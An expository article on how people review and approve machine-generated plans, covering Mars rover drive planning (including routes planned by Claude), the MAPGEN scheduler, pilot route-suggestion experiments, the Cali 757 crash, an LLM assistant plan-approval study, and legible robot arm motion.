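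Planners at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which operates the rovers, have hours to look for mistakes, while a robotaxi's remote assistant has seconds. Perseverance's planning tools had to fit a five-hour timeline, according to JPL's *Robot Sequencing and Visualization Platform (RSVP)*. Rovers are the strongest case for requiring approval before a machine acts, because waiting does little harm and a mistake can end the mission.

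### A planning day

Each planning shift begins with the results of the last drive. *Perseverance Rapid Traverse Campaign* (Rankin, Del Sesto and colleagues, 2023) describes how an analyst checks whether any faults stopped the rover early, whether all its wheels are on the ground and whether the pictures show hazards near or under it. The analyst then declares driving "Go" or "No-Go". The radio link can't carry everything in time, so the rover sends the most useful data first, including images of the ground around its wheels and a mosaic of the direction it will probably drive in next.

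Software combines pairs of images from the rover's navigation cameras into a 3D model of the nearby ground. For more distant ground, planners rely on orbital images, in which each pixel typically covers 30 to 60 centimetres. JPL's *Autonomous Systems Help NASA’s Perseverance Do More Science on Mars* shows the rover steering around a rock 35 centimetres across, which would fill about one pixel of an orbital image. Planners therefore can't count on seeing a rock that small before they approve a route past it.

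The planners draw the drive in a program called MobSketch. They typically choose the exact path for up to the first 30 metres, where they have good images. Beyond that, they place waypoints, or intermediate goals, up to about 120 metres apart. They also draw keep-out zones, which the rover must not enter, and keep-in zones, which it must not leave. MobSketch turns the drawing into commands and updates them whenever a planner moves something.

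Next, the software animates the drive over the terrain model. On Spirit and Opportunity, the team reviewed this animation every day before going through the individual commands. Other programs check the commands against the mission's flight rules, which exist to prevent faults and unsafe behaviour. They also estimate how long the drive will take. The estimate has to include easily forgotten tasks, such as copying the rover's stored images from one computer to another, which can take up to an hour after a long drive. Any images not copied may be lost during the next drive.

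Finally, the team signs off on the plan and transmits it, according to JPL's *NASA’s Self-Driving Perseverance Mars Rover Takes the Wheel*. If the simulation fails, the team may hold the plan back. In March 2022, it cancelled a drive because of a problem with a tool that simulates command sequences. The cause was apparently a file-size limit, since Rankin and colleagues report that long drives early in that campaign produced more simulated output than one tool could handle. The team left some of the drive commands out of the model so the rover could keep driving, but the simulation covered less of each plan.

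### What each program models

MobSketch belongs to a larger set of tools called RSVP, originally the Rover Sequencing and Visualization Program. RSVP has two main parts. RoSE, the sequence editor, lists every command in a plan as text, and HyperDrive, the driving simulator, shows a three-dimensional rover carrying out those commands.

JPL's *Mars 2020 RSVP (Robot Sequencing and Visualization Platform)* (2025) describes a newer part of the platform, Surface Simulation (SSim), which uses the rover's own flight software to predict how it will respond to commands in a reconstructed Martian landscape. For the older Curiosity rover's version, JPL's *RSVP for MSL* lists two more programs, SEQGEN and rp-check, for calculating resources and validating sequences. The resources include time, power and temperature, according to the engineering magazine Tech Briefs.

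| Program | What it models or checks | A mistake it could catch |
|---|---|---|
| RoSE | The wording of each command and the values it allows | A number outside the permitted range |
| HyperDrive | The rover's body, arm and wheels on the terrain model | An arm movement that would hit the rover |
| SSim | The flight software's response to the commands | A command that does something the planner didn't expect |
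| SEQGEN and rp-check | Time, power and temperature; whether the sequence is valid | A drive that would use too much power |

SSim resembles the supervisory prediction that Warner described in 1969, in which the forecast includes a copy of the automatic controller. Because SSim uses the real flight software, the simulated rover should respond to a command as the real rover would, even if the planner has misunderstood the command. But simulation doesn't reveal every fault in that software. In 2022 a previously unknown bug reset Perseverance's software during a drive, and the rover didn't drive again for four sols.

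Maxwell and colleagues describe mistakes that the earlier tools caught. One planner had positioned Spirit's or Opportunity's arm using five joint angles that looked unremarkable as numbers. HyperDrive reported a collision in the next command, and the picture showed that when the cluster of tools at the end of the arm turned, one of them would hit the rover's own forearm. Another time, the simulated arm suddenly became very slow. The planner looked up the command in RoSE and found a speed setting of 0.1 instead of 1.0.

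These examples show that planners use the preview to find errors, which the studies of path displays in cars never tested. The examples don't show how many errors planners miss. Maxwell and colleagues say nobody had tried to measure the benefit of combining text and pictures.

### What people approve when the rover steers itself

Beyond the first few dozen metres, planners often approve only the waypoints, the zones and the time allowed, not an exact path. The rover's navigation software, AutoNav, builds a height map from photographs taken during the drive and chooses a route to the next waypoint. Planners can still simulate the whole drive, but the simulation shows only one possible route. The rover may take another if it meets a rock too small to see from orbit.

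By 11 October 2026, Perseverance had driven 45.22 kilometres, more than any other vehicle on another world. Byrd (2026), in *NASA’s Perseverance rover on Mars sets off-world driving record*, reports that it used AutoNav to evaluate the terrain for more than 90 per cent of that distance, compared with about 5 per cent for Spirit and Opportunity. Maimone, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Roving on the Edge*, also say that over 90 per cent of the driving was autonomous, but their breakdown up to December 2025 shows that the rover steered itself around obstacles for 75 per cent of the distance and followed the path sent from Earth for another 23 per cent. The 75 per cent figure is the better measure of how much of the route the rover chose itself, because the higher figure probably includes stretches where it mapped the ground but didn't use the map to steer.

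AutoNav detects large rocks and steep slopes but not hazards such as sand, so planners have to mark those as keep-out zones. The rover gradually becomes less certain of its own position as it drives, and therefore of where the zones are. NASA's *First Multiple-Sol Drive* explains that the rover compensates by enlarging every zone by its estimated position error. If two zones are w metres apart and the error is u metres, the gap left for the rover is

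w − 2u

metres wide. For example, a 40-metre gap shrinks to 10 metres when the error reaches 15 metres, and closes completely at 20.

In March 2022, Perseverance's route led between two crater rims, which planners had marked as keep-out zones to stop it from driving into a crater. After the rover had driven about 470 metres over a weekend, the zones had grown enough to block the way, and it stopped. The planners had expected this. They couldn't know the rover's exact path, but they could predict what it would do when it reached the limits they had set. They used new images to correct its estimated position, and it drove on through the gap.

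In April 2022 the team planned drives without knowing where the rover was. Data from one day's drive would arrive too late for the next planning shift, so planners sent the earlier commands again with extra waypoints at the end. The rover kept track of which leg it had reached and carried on from there. The plan had to work whether the rover was still at the start, somewhere along the route or off to one side avoiding an obstacle, so a simulated drive from a single starting point would have been a poor guide to what the team was approving. The rover covered 699.9 metres in three sols this way.

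Perseverance can now correct its own position by comparing its pictures with an orbital map. The first full run of the mission was on 2 February 2026, after a 159-metre drive. The processor that does this has some faulty memory, so the rover accepts a new position only if two runs agree, normally to within 10 centimetres. The first attempt failed, but the next two gave identical answers. The rover can now shrink its enlarged keep-out zones without waiting for people on Earth, which should allow much longer drives from a single plan. It also schedules some of its own activities, using software that Chien, Francis and Gaines (2026) describe in *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*.

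### The drives that Claude planned

On 8 and 10 December 2025, Perseverance drove 210 and 246 metres along routes planned by Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) describes them as the first AI-planned drives on another world. AutoNav already chose the rover's path between waypoints, and Claude took over the planners' job of placing the waypoints.

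JPL's engineers first gave Claude data and lessons from years of driving the rover. Claude then analysed high-resolution orbital images and slope data from elevation models to find bedrock, boulder fields, sand ripples and other features. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* explains that Claude built the route from ten-metre segments, then criticised and revised its own waypoints. It wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language.

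The engineers ran these commands through a digital twin, a software replica of the rover for testing commands before they are sent. They checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables, which are values that a rover reports about itself. JPL says the aim was to ensure the commands would work with the flight software. Anthropic says the simulation also checked the rover's projected positions and checked for hazards along the route.

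The number of variables, half a million, is a poor measure of how many different mistakes the check could catch, because many of the values presumably depend on the same terrain model. If that model left out a patch of soft sand, the rover's simulated position, speed and power use could all be wrong but still consistent with one another.

JPL's planners also reviewed the routes and made what Anthropic calls minor changes. In the one example Anthropic gives, the route went through a narrow corridor with sand ripples on both sides. The planners divided that part of the route more finely because ground-level images, which Claude hadn't seen, showed the ripples more clearly. JPL's announcement says that Claude used the same imagery and data as human planners, but by Anthropic's account the reviewers had at least one source that Claude lacked.

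The reviewers improved the route because they had a second view of the sand. This is good evidence for giving reviewers information that the planner didn't have. Neither JPL nor Anthropic mentions any error that the digital twin found, though it may have found some.

Both drives succeeded. A NASA image caption describes the rover's actual path on 10 December as very close to the seven-waypoint route Claude planned. But two successes are too few to establish how reliable the method is. Even if one in ten AI-planned routes had a serious flaw, two routes would both be sound 81 per cent of the time. It's also unclear how the drives would have gone without the planners' changes to the routes.

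After the drive, planners could review AutoNav's decisions in a tool called Caspian. JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars* shows the paths the rover was considering at each moment and helps explain why it chose one over the others. This review comes too late to stop a bad drive, but planners can use what they learn in the next plan.

Anthropic reports that the engineers estimate that using Claude this way will halve the time it takes to plan a route. It doesn't say whether reviewing the route will also take less time. A planner has to study the ground along the route to place every waypoint herself, but someone reviewing a finished route could easily look only at the parts that seem difficult, and might need longer to understand why the rest goes where it does.

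In August, Loupia (2026) reported in *Le rover Perseverance roule désormais presque seul sur Mars* that NASA was still testing an AI tool for preparing the rover's routes. In Byrd's account of the distance record in October, rover planners on Earth still chose the waypoints, so AI planning had probably not become routine by then.

### Slippery and featureless ground

Simulation works best for what engineers can specify precisely, such as the shape of the rover, the format of a command or the power a motor uses. Maxwell and colleagues show a simulated view from one of Opportunity's cameras that is nearly identical to the picture the rover later took. Forecasts of driving time can also be quite accurate. Before the 2022 campaign, planners predicted that Perseverance would reach its destination in 22 drives averaging 218 metres of progress. The rover took 24 drives averaging 201 metres, partly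 because of the software reset and a detour to study the ground with radar.

Soil is much harder to simulate, because pictures show its surface but not how well it will hold a wheel. Engineers measure the problem as slip:

slip = 1 − (distance the rover moves ÷ distance its wheels roll)

In autumn 2024 Perseverance began climbing the rim of Jezero Crater by a route called Summerland Trail. The slope was initially 15 to 20 degrees, and planners expected an easy climb because the ground looked like terrain that Perseverance and Curiosity had crossed before. But the ground was much looser than it looked, and many drives ended early because the wheels slipped. The planners tried driving across the slope and backwards, and eventually got the rover up by moving to the northern side, where rocks showed through.

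At another site, Midtoya, slip exceeded 94 per cent on slopes of about 20 degrees. At that rate, a rover whose wheels turn far enough to drive 100 metres moves less than six metres. The science team gave up on the site. A simulation can include slip, but someone has to choose a value for it, and a value based on the pictures of Summerland Trail would have been far too low.

The rover therefore has to check for slip during the drive. It compares successive images to measure how far it has actually moved, a method called visual odometry, and stops if slip exceeds a limit set by the planners. Visual odometry succeeds 99.83 per cent of the time, but it needs visible features to track, and smooth, open ground that would look ideal in an animation of the drive can have too few. In late 2024, the method failed 34 times on one such 75-metre stretch, which was 42 per cent of all its failures in the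 mission up to December 2025.

After these failures stopped two drives, the planners turned off the standard protection and required only one successful measurement every 20 metres. They chose that distance because the rover is designed to free itself even after its wheels have rolled 20 metres without moving it forward. They also knew from the previous drives that the ground was firm. The failures continued for the first 26 metres of the next drive, until the rover reached ground with more features and the measurements returned to normal.

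## Planning tools in which people edit and approve machine proposals

Planners of a Mars rover's day have to fit in drives, photographs, measurements and radio sessions without running out of time or power. For Spirit and Opportunity, scientists requested more observations than the rovers could make, so that no capacity went to waste. Planners used a program called MAPGEN to sort through these requests.

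In mixed-initiative planning, a person and a program take turns proposing, changing and checking the same plan. The person can change any part of the plan, and the software works out the consequences. Designers have to decide who makes the first proposal, because a finished plan from the computer can influence what the person looks at before approving it.

### Scheduling a rover's day with MAPGEN

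*Mixed-Initiative Planning in MAPGEN*, by the tool's developers (Bresina, Jónsson and colleagues), describes how people used MAPGEN. The rover team had 19.5 hours to study the latest data, choose the next day's goals, schedule them and write the commands. Each schedule went to an approval meeting, where a planner had to defend it to scientists and engineers.

A MAPGEN schedule consists of activities linked by constraints. Some constraints are safety rules, such as not moving the arm while the rover is driving. Others come from scientists, who might want several atmospheric measurements at least 30 minutes apart. The software also adds its own constraints. For example, if two activities must not overlap, it has to put one of them first, and the choice may be arbitrary.

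Most timing constraints set a minimum and maximum gap between two events:

minimum gap ≤ start of B − start of A ≤ maximum gap

Suppose measurement B must start 30 to 60 minutes after measurement A, and no later than 12:15. A is scheduled for 10:30 and B for 11:15. If the planner drags A to 11:30, B must start between 12:00 and 12:15. MAPGEN moves it to 12:00 because it tries to change the existing schedule as little as possible. It prevents the planner from dragging A past 11:45, because B could then not start by 12:15.

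This automatic repair keeps the schedule valid, but the planner may not understand why an activity won't move any further. MAPGEN could list a minimal set of conflicting constraints, which planners found useful when they were editing the constraints themselves. While they were building a schedule, however, the list could contain hundreds of constraints, many of which came from choices the software had made. Only the developers used these long lists, to look for bugs. The developers later worked on summaries that were typically about a tenth as long, but for a list of 300 constraints, a planner under time pressure would still have to read 30.

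MAPGEN could also build an entire schedule at the press of a button. Planners rarely used this feature, even though its schedules fitted in nearly as many observations as possible. The schedules had no intuitive structure, which made them hard to defend at the approval meeting. They also ignored preferences that nobody had entered into the software. For instance, a scientist could require a reading between 10:00 and 15:00 but couldn't ask for it to be as close to noon as possible.

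Planners usually added a few requests at a time and let MAPGEN find room for them. They could also suggest a rough time for a single activity. The final schedule was often similar to a fully automatic one, but planners understood it better because they had seen it built up step by step. They also had a good reason to understand it, since they had to explain it to a room full of experts. Bresina and colleagues didn't measure whether planners who worked incrementally found more mistakes.

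### Explaining why an activity doesn't fit

The developers concluded that planners needed better explanations, especially of why the software could not do something. Planners also wanted answers to practical questions, such as which activities they would have to drop to let the rover drive further. According to Bresina's *Mixed-Initiative Planning in Space Mission Operations* (2007), experience with MAPGEN influenced the design of the planning system for the next rover mission, Curiosity.

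*Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (2020) describes Crosscheck, an explanation tool for Perseverance's automated scheduler. Users can look at the schedule after each step the scheduler takes. If an activity doesn't fit, Crosscheck shows why and indicates which constraints to change. In the example above, it might point to B's 12:15 deadline. The user still has to judge whether that deadline is only a preference or protects something important.

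Crosscheck's stated purpose is to build trust in the scheduler. An explanation of why a request failed is useful even to someone who already trusts the software, because it helps her decide what to change. But it helps her little when the scheduler places an activity at a bad time, because that request hasn't failed.

### Suggesting a route to airline pilots

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, tested how computer suggestions affect the plans people choose. Thirty airline pilots, who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying, had to reroute simulated flights around bad weather. The researchers randomly assigned ten pilots to each of three versions of a planning tool.

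All three versions showed current and forecast weather, and calculated the fuel and time each route would take. In the first, pilots sketched routes on a map, one point at a time. The second added a tool that found the shortest route within limits the pilot set on turbulence and rain. The third also suggested a route at the start of each case, with the limits set to no turbulence and no rain. After about an hour and a half of training, every pilot worked through the same four cases in the same order.

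| Case | Choice | Sketching only | Route finder | Automatic suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Line of storms | The computer's northern route | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| 2. Storms, with headwinds to the south | North, as the computer suggested | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 3. Scattered storms, poor suggestion | The computer's eastern route | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| 4. Isolated storm | North, as the computer suggested | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

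The second case shows the value of a route finder. Four of the pilots who could only sketch routes went south, which used about 3 per cent more fuel and took eight minutes longer. Three of the sketching pilots hadn't looked at the winds. Sketching also made it hard to search so many possible routes. In the third case, one pilot went all the way round the storms to the east and used 24 per cent more fuel than he would have on a reasonable western route.

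The researchers included the third case to see what would happen when the computer gave bad advice. The computer suggested an eastern route between two severe thunderstorms that could grow and merge. It did not account for this danger because it treated the weather forecast as certain. Four of the ten pilots who automatically received this suggestion chose it.

Layton and colleagues stress this 40 per cent figure in their conclusions. But one of the ten sketching pilots came up with the same poor route unaided, so the suggestion can't account for every bad choice. The groups were also small. If five of the 20 pilots in these two groups would have chosen the eastern route whichever tool they used, chance would put at most one of them in the sketching group about 15 per cent of the time.

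Nine of the ten pilots who received the suggestion worked out routes in more than one direction, compared with five of the sketching pilots and three of those with the route finder. Several considered a western route but rejected it after seeing moderate turbulence at some altitudes near its end. They then went back to the computer's route without examining its dangers as closely. One of them said afterwards that he preferred the western route.

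Their mistake was to judge the alternative by one flaw and keep the suggestion by default. Counting the alternatives they looked at would therefore have overstated how well this group checked. Layton and colleagues argue that "overreliance" is too shallow a label for what happened, and that designers need to know which features of a tool led people to overlook which facts.

The first case, where all the popular routes were reasonable, suggests a possible explanation. Pilots who sketched routes had to choose the next leg at a point close to the storm, so they zoomed in there. They saw how near the shortest route came to the forecast storm and wondered whether the forecast might be wrong. Six of them chose a route further north. Most pilots who received a complete route looked at it on the national map and decided it seemed fine.

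### Who proposes first

The sketching group never saw a suggestion from the computer, so the experiment doesn't quite show that people should always propose a plan before seeing the computer's. The other two groups could both get complete routes from the computer, and their results were similar in the first and third cases even though one group had to ask for the routes. Getting a complete route may have mattered more than whether it appeared automatically.

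The computer's proposal also depended on the limits pilots set. In the third case, it proposed the poor eastern route when pilots asked for no turbulence and no rain, and a better western route when they allowed light turbulence and rain. The strictest limits led to the more dangerous plan because the computer applied them only to the forecast.

A better test of the order would show everyone the same suggestion but have half of them sketch a route first. Sketching first would take longer, but it might make people notice the uncertain weather, and they could then use the suggestion to find a route they had missed.

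Layton and colleagues propose that the computer display the best route on each side of a storm, so that pilots have to compare them. They caution that pilots might then concentrate on those routes and miss a better one. A warning when a suggested route passes close to a developing storm would address the third case more directly, but only if designers had anticipated that danger.

*Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* describes how the team repeated the experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who plan flights from the ground. Smith and colleagues (1997) drew on both groups in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* and concluded that an early suggestion can affect how people understand the situation as well as how they compare solutions. If so, a person asked to check a plan she has already seen may be unable to give a fully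 independent opinion.

### Checking a new route before pressing "execute"

In an airliner's cockpit, the pilot usually proposes a route change and the computer previews it. On a Boeing 757, the pilot types a new destination or waypoint into the flight management system, the computer that navigates the aircraft. The map display shows the new route as a dashed white line. When the pilot presses "execute", the line turns solid magenta and, if the computer is steering, the aircraft follows it. The preview lets the pilot check that she typed what she meant and that the computer interpreted it correctly.

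This safeguard failed on American Airlines flight 965 on 20 December 1995. According to the *Cali Accident Report* (1996) by Aeronautica Civil, Colombia's civil aviation authority, the aircraft was descending at night into a valley near Cali when the controller offered the pilots a more direct approach to a different runway. They accepted after a four-second exchange and then had little time to prepare.

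An earlier entry had removed the points between the aircraft and Cali from the map. One of these was Tulua, where the new approach began, and the crew passed it without noticing. One of the pilots then entered R, the approach chart's identifier for Rozo, a beacon near the runway. In the computer's database, R called up Romeo, a beacon in Bogotá, 132 miles east-northeast of Cali. The pilot would have had to type ROZO to select Rozo.

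The aircraft turned left, away from Cali, and flew east for about a minute while still descending. When the pilots realised they were off course and turned back, mountains lay between them and the runway. The ground proximity warning sounded 13 seconds before the cockpit recording ended. The crash killed 159 of the 163 people on board.

When investigators later entered R in a simulator, the dashed preview line pointed off the map to the east-northeast, although the airport was to the south. The preview would probably have revealed the mistake before anyone pressed "execute". The airline's rules also required pilots to verify the coordinates and get the other pilot's approval before changing course through the computer. Aeronautica Civil found that the crew did neither, mainly because they were rushing.

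The pilot had to press the button to change course, but nothing in the system could make him look at the line first. Having a person propose the route also did not guarantee that the person would check it. The crew's confusion about where they were would have made checking harder too, because a supervisor needs some idea of where a line should go to recognise that it goes the wrong way.

The map display didn't show terrain, so when the pilots turned back towards the runway, a route through a mountain looked the same as one along the valley. They could have caught the wrong beacon by checking the line on the display carefully, but they needed a chart or another source of information to see the mountain. Aeronautica Civil recommended that manufacturers develop ways to show terrain on these displays.

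The official probable causes include the crew's inadequate use of automation and their failure to abandon the approach. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Boeing 757-223 N651AA, Wednesday 20 December 1995* quotes two contributing factors in the computer's design. The computer removed intermediate points from the display after a direct routing, and it used different names from those on the charts. Boeing had developed a software change that kept those points visible, but this aircraft didn't have it.

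Training probably wouldn't have been enough either. American Airlines had used an earlier crash near Kathmandu to teach its pilots about the same kind of confusion, and Aeronautica Civil thought this crew had probably taken the course.

### Approving plans from a language-model assistant

Assistants built on language models can write a plan in ordinary sentences, ask the user to approve or edit it, and then carry it out. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this arrangement with 248 people and six simulated tasks, including paying a credit card bill, booking a flight and planning a trip to Japan. The assistant used GPT-3.5-turbo, a model far weaker than today's.

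The assistant always wrote the first plan. About half of the participants could edit it by adding, deleting, rewriting or splitting steps, while the others could not change it. Separately, about half could check and correct each action as the assistant carried out the plan, while the others only received the result. This produced four groups of between 60 and 64 people. Three of the six original plans were good and three were faulty.

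The researchers asked everyone whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. The clearest results come from the two groups that couldn't edit, because they all judged the same plans. They mostly said yes. On average, they expressed distrust about 13 per cent of the time for both faulty and good plans, so their answers didn't distinguish between the two.

Some faults were hard to spot. In a currency task, the assistant put two transactions into one step, but the software could perform only one action per step, so it missed a transaction. The plan included everything the user had asked for, and only someone who remembered this rule from the tutorial would have seen the problem. Without editing, the task failed every time, yet between 80 and 89 per cent of people trusted the plan.

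The researchers also judged the credit card plan faulty, but the assistant completed that task correctly 78 per cent of the time without intervention, so trusting it was more reasonable than the scoring suggests. Participants were also giving an opinion rather than deciding whether to stop the plan, and they might have been more careful with their own money.

Editing raised success on the currency task from zero to between 10 and 13 per cent, but it made the three good plans worse. Their average quality scores fell from a perfect 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8. With the simplest of the three, setting and changing an alarm, success fell from 89–95 per cent to 75–82 per cent. An edit button therefore carries a risk that a plain approval button doesn't, because people can use it to make a good plan worse.

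Over all six tasks, success ranged from 47 per cent for people who could only edit the plan to 56 per cent for those who could also correct the actions, but the groups did not differ significantly. People who had more to do reported a higher mental load. Nobody wrote a plan before seeing the assistant's, so the experiment didn't test whether doing so would have helped people find the faults.

Checking individual actions did help with the trip to Japan. The plan was correct, but when the assistant carried it out, it often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. The success rate was between 3 and 6 per cent when the assistant acted alone, and 22 or 23 per cent when people could correct each action. People couldn't have caught this mistake by reading the plan, because the assistant only made the mistake afterwards.

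## Robot motion that shows where the robot is going

Someone working beside a robot arm may have no written plan or screen to check, but she can watch the arm. If it sets off towards the red cup in a way that rules out the blue one, the start of the movement is a preview of the rest. This preview needs no extra equipment, but it begins only when the arm moves, so a supervisor who sees the arm heading for the wrong cup has to stop it mid-movement. The preview's usefulness depends on the motion's legibility, which is how early and how confidently an observer can infer the robot's goal from it.

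### Predictable and legible motion

In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) distinguished legible motion from predictable motion. A movement is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, and legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can work it out quickly and confidently. When two cups stand close together, a straight reach for the right-hand one is predictable, but at first the arm could be going for either. Swinging the arm out to the right is less direct but makes the goal clear sooner. If the cups are far apart, a straight reach is both predictable and legible.

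Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, turned both properties into scores that a planner can calculate. They assume that people expect robots to move efficiently. Every path has a cost C, such as its length, and the cheapest path to a goal is the most predictable one. To score legibility, they estimate what an observer would infer after watching the arm move from its start S to its current position Q:

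P(G | path so far) = (1/Z) × P(G) × exp(−C(S→Q) − V(Q→G)) / exp(−V(S→G))

G is one possible goal, and P(G) is the probability the observer gave it before the arm moved. C(S→Q) is the cost of the path so far, V(Q→G) is the lowest remaining cost to G, and V(S→G) is the lowest cost from the start to G. Z makes the probabilities of all the goals add up to 1.

The fraction measures how much of a detour the arm is making if G is its goal. Its whole path would then total at least C(S→Q) + V(Q→G), compared with a minimum of V(S→G) from the start. The probability of G falls exponentially as the difference between these totals grows. Strictly, the calculation should cover every path the arm might take to G, but Dragan and Srinivasa approximate them all by the one with the lowest C.

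The legibility of a whole movement is the average probability of the true goal, G*, over time:

legibility = ∫ P(G* | path up to t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

The weight f(t) is typically T − t, where T is the duration of the movement, so early moments count most.

### Two cups, two paths

Suppose two cups stand 20 centimetres apart, and a robot's hand starts 60 centimetres back from the midpoint between them and reaches for the right-hand cup. An observer initially thinks both cups are equally likely targets. The cost of a motion is its path length, with one unit for every four centimetres. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) also uses path length as the cost, and uses the same legibility score to study when people correct robots.

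A third of the way through the movement, the hand is 20 centimetres forward. It is 3.3 centimetres to the right of the centre line on a straight path and 12 centimetres on a curved path. Two thirds of the way through, it is 40 centimetres forward, and 6.7 centimetres to the right on the straight path or 15 centimetres on the curved one.

| Moment | Path | Distance to right cup | Distance to left cup | Probability of right cup |
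|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third | Straight | 40.6 cm | 42.2 cm | 60% |
| One third | Curved | 40.0 cm | 45.7 cm | 80% |
| Two thirds | Straight | 20.3 cm | 26.0 cm | 81% |
| Two thirds | Curved | 20.6 cm | 32.0 cm | 95% |

Only the remaining distances to the cups affect the probability, because the path so far has the same length whichever cup is the goal and both cups are equally far from the start. At the first moment on the curved path, the left cup is 5.6 centimetres, or 1.4 units, further away than the right, so the probability that the right cup is the goal is 1/(1 + exp(−1.4)), or 80 per cent. The observer is about as sure after a third of the curved movement as after two thirds of the straight one. Legibility, averaged over these two moments with the earlier one counting double, is 0.85 for the curve and 0.67 for the straight line. The curve is about three centimetres longer than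 the straight line.

Someone who initially thought there was an 80 per cent chance that the robot would take the left cup would only be at even odds after seeing the first third of the curved path.

### When exaggeration confuses people

Because the cost so far cancels out, the formula does not penalise even a wild detour. If the hand moved 20 centimetres forward and then swung a full metre to the right, the formula would give the right-hand cup a probability of 99 per cent. A real observer would probably wonder whether the robot had broken down. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore limit the total cost of the path. They call the range within this limit a trust region, because they trust their model of the observer only there.

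The researchers tested seven limits with videos of a moving dot and collected 297 usable responses. People stopped the video when they thought they knew the goal, and earlier correct answers scored higher. Scores rose as the limit was relaxed to 40, then levelled off. The researchers had expected scores to fall at higher limits, but they didn't clearly do so, even at 320. At that limit, people tended either to guess almost immediately or to wait until the end, which suggested that the middle of the movement was confusing.

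In a follow-up, 90 people saw only the first half of the movement. They were more confident and more often right with the limit at 40 than with the straight path or the limit at 320. With the limit at 320, they were also more inclined to believe that the robot was heading for neither goal. A supervisor who reached that conclusion might stop a good plan.

### Tests with videos

An earlier experiment, with 432 people recruited online, compared predictable and legible reaches by three characters: a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB and a human. Legible reaches scored 6.75 and predictable ones 5.73 on the same kind of speed-and-accuracy measure, on which random answers would have averaged 2.5. The difference was statistically significant, but the type of motion explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in scores.

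The predictable reach matched people's expectations better for the dot and the human, but not for HERB. Dragan and Srinivasa asked five more people how they thought HERB would reach for the object, and got five different answers. One person thought its hand was so big that it would knock over the other object, and another expected it to move one joint at a time. The cost function in the formula represents what the observer considers efficient, and these observers disagreed about what was efficient for HERB. A planner that assumes the wrong cost function could exaggerate the robot's motion in a way that means nothing to the person watching.

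### Working beside a real robot

In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, Dragan, Bauman and colleagues had 18 people prepare tea orders with a robot. The robot fetched a coloured cup while the person collected ingredients from bins of the same colour, so anyone who could tell early which cup the robot was reaching for could start collecting early. Each person worked with legible motion, predictable motion and "functional" motion, which only had to reach the cup without hitting anything.

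When the cups were close together, people identified the right one 33 per cent sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 participants were faster. When the cups were far apart, there was no difference. Functional motion was much worse than either, but the researchers had chosen the least legible of several computed paths for it.

People identified the cup sooner, but this did not significantly shorten the whole task. Some people guessed correctly but then looked back at the robot to make sure, which slowed them down. That second look may be worth the time for a supervisor.

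Twelve of the 18 preferred the legible motion. They also tended to rate it as more predictable, even though it was less direct. When the researchers showed videos to 16 other people who didn't have to infer anything, they chose the predictable motion as closer to what they had expected about 70 per cent of the time. Dragan and colleagues think the tea makers decided afterwards that they would have expected the motion that had helped them. A questionnaire is therefore a poor way to find out what people expect a robot to do.

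### Correcting a robot's mistakes

The robot in the tea task always chose the right cup, but the one in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) made mistakes. Sixty people each watched a robot arm place 64 coloured shapes and could push the arm towards the correct hole. The arm's motion was legible, predictable or deliberately misleading. Without correction, a competent version of the robot would have placed 48 of the shapes correctly and an incompetent version 16.

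People held back necessary corrections more with the incompetent robot and made more unnecessary ones with the competent robot. The researchers had instead expected people to trust the competent robot too much and miss its errors, and to correct the incompetent one too often. When the motion was legible or predictable, people were also more sensitive to flaws in the competent robot's behaviour. But being able to see where an arm is going doesn't guarantee that a person will stop it. Fatigue may partly explain these results, since each correction took physical effort and the incompetent robot needed three times as many.

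A robot can also use motion to show what it has inferred about a person's goal. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, worked on robot arms that help people with motor impairments. The user steers with a joystick while the software infers which object she wants and adds its own movement. Thirty times a second, the software looks for a movement that makes progress towards that object and would be unlikely if she wanted a different one.

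In a simulation with two targets in almost the same direction, 20 people had to say at the halfway point which one the software had inferred. They were right 54 per cent of the time with ordinary assistance, hardly better than guessing, compared with 96 per cent with moderately legible motion and 99 per cent with strongly legible motion. Some found the strong version too assertive. In a test with a real arm, 15 people put 27 per cent less effort into steering when the motion was legible, but each reach took 11.1 seconds instead of 9.9.

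Liu and colleagues didn't test what happens when the software is confident but wrong. Legible motion should make such a mistake easier to see. But as the software becomes more confident and the arm gets closer to the object, the user's share of control drops from 60 per cent to as little as 20 per cent, which could make the mistake harder to correct.

### Crowded tables and other viewpoints

With more objects on the table, a path that curves away from one can curve towards another. Suppose the example had a third cup 20 centimetres to the right of the target, and all three cups were equally likely to be the goal at the start. A third of the way through, the curved path would give the target only a 32 per cent chance and the new cup 60 per cent, while the straight path would give the target 42 per cent. Dragan and Srinivasa likewise found that the most legible path to the middle of three goals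 was the predictable one.

*Through the Clutter* (Schmidt-Wolf, Becker and colleagues, 2024) tested this with real robots and 40 people, who guessed the target after seeing part of each reach. It compared an established planner with a new one that steered the hand away from other objects. With both planners, guesses were much further from the correct object when 20 objects cluttered the table than when five stood in a row. The planners did about equally well on the tidy table, but the new one did better on the cluttered table, so a planner's results on a tidy table are a poor guide to how it will do on a workbench. Many participants found sharp turns confusing and asked for smoother or straighter movements.

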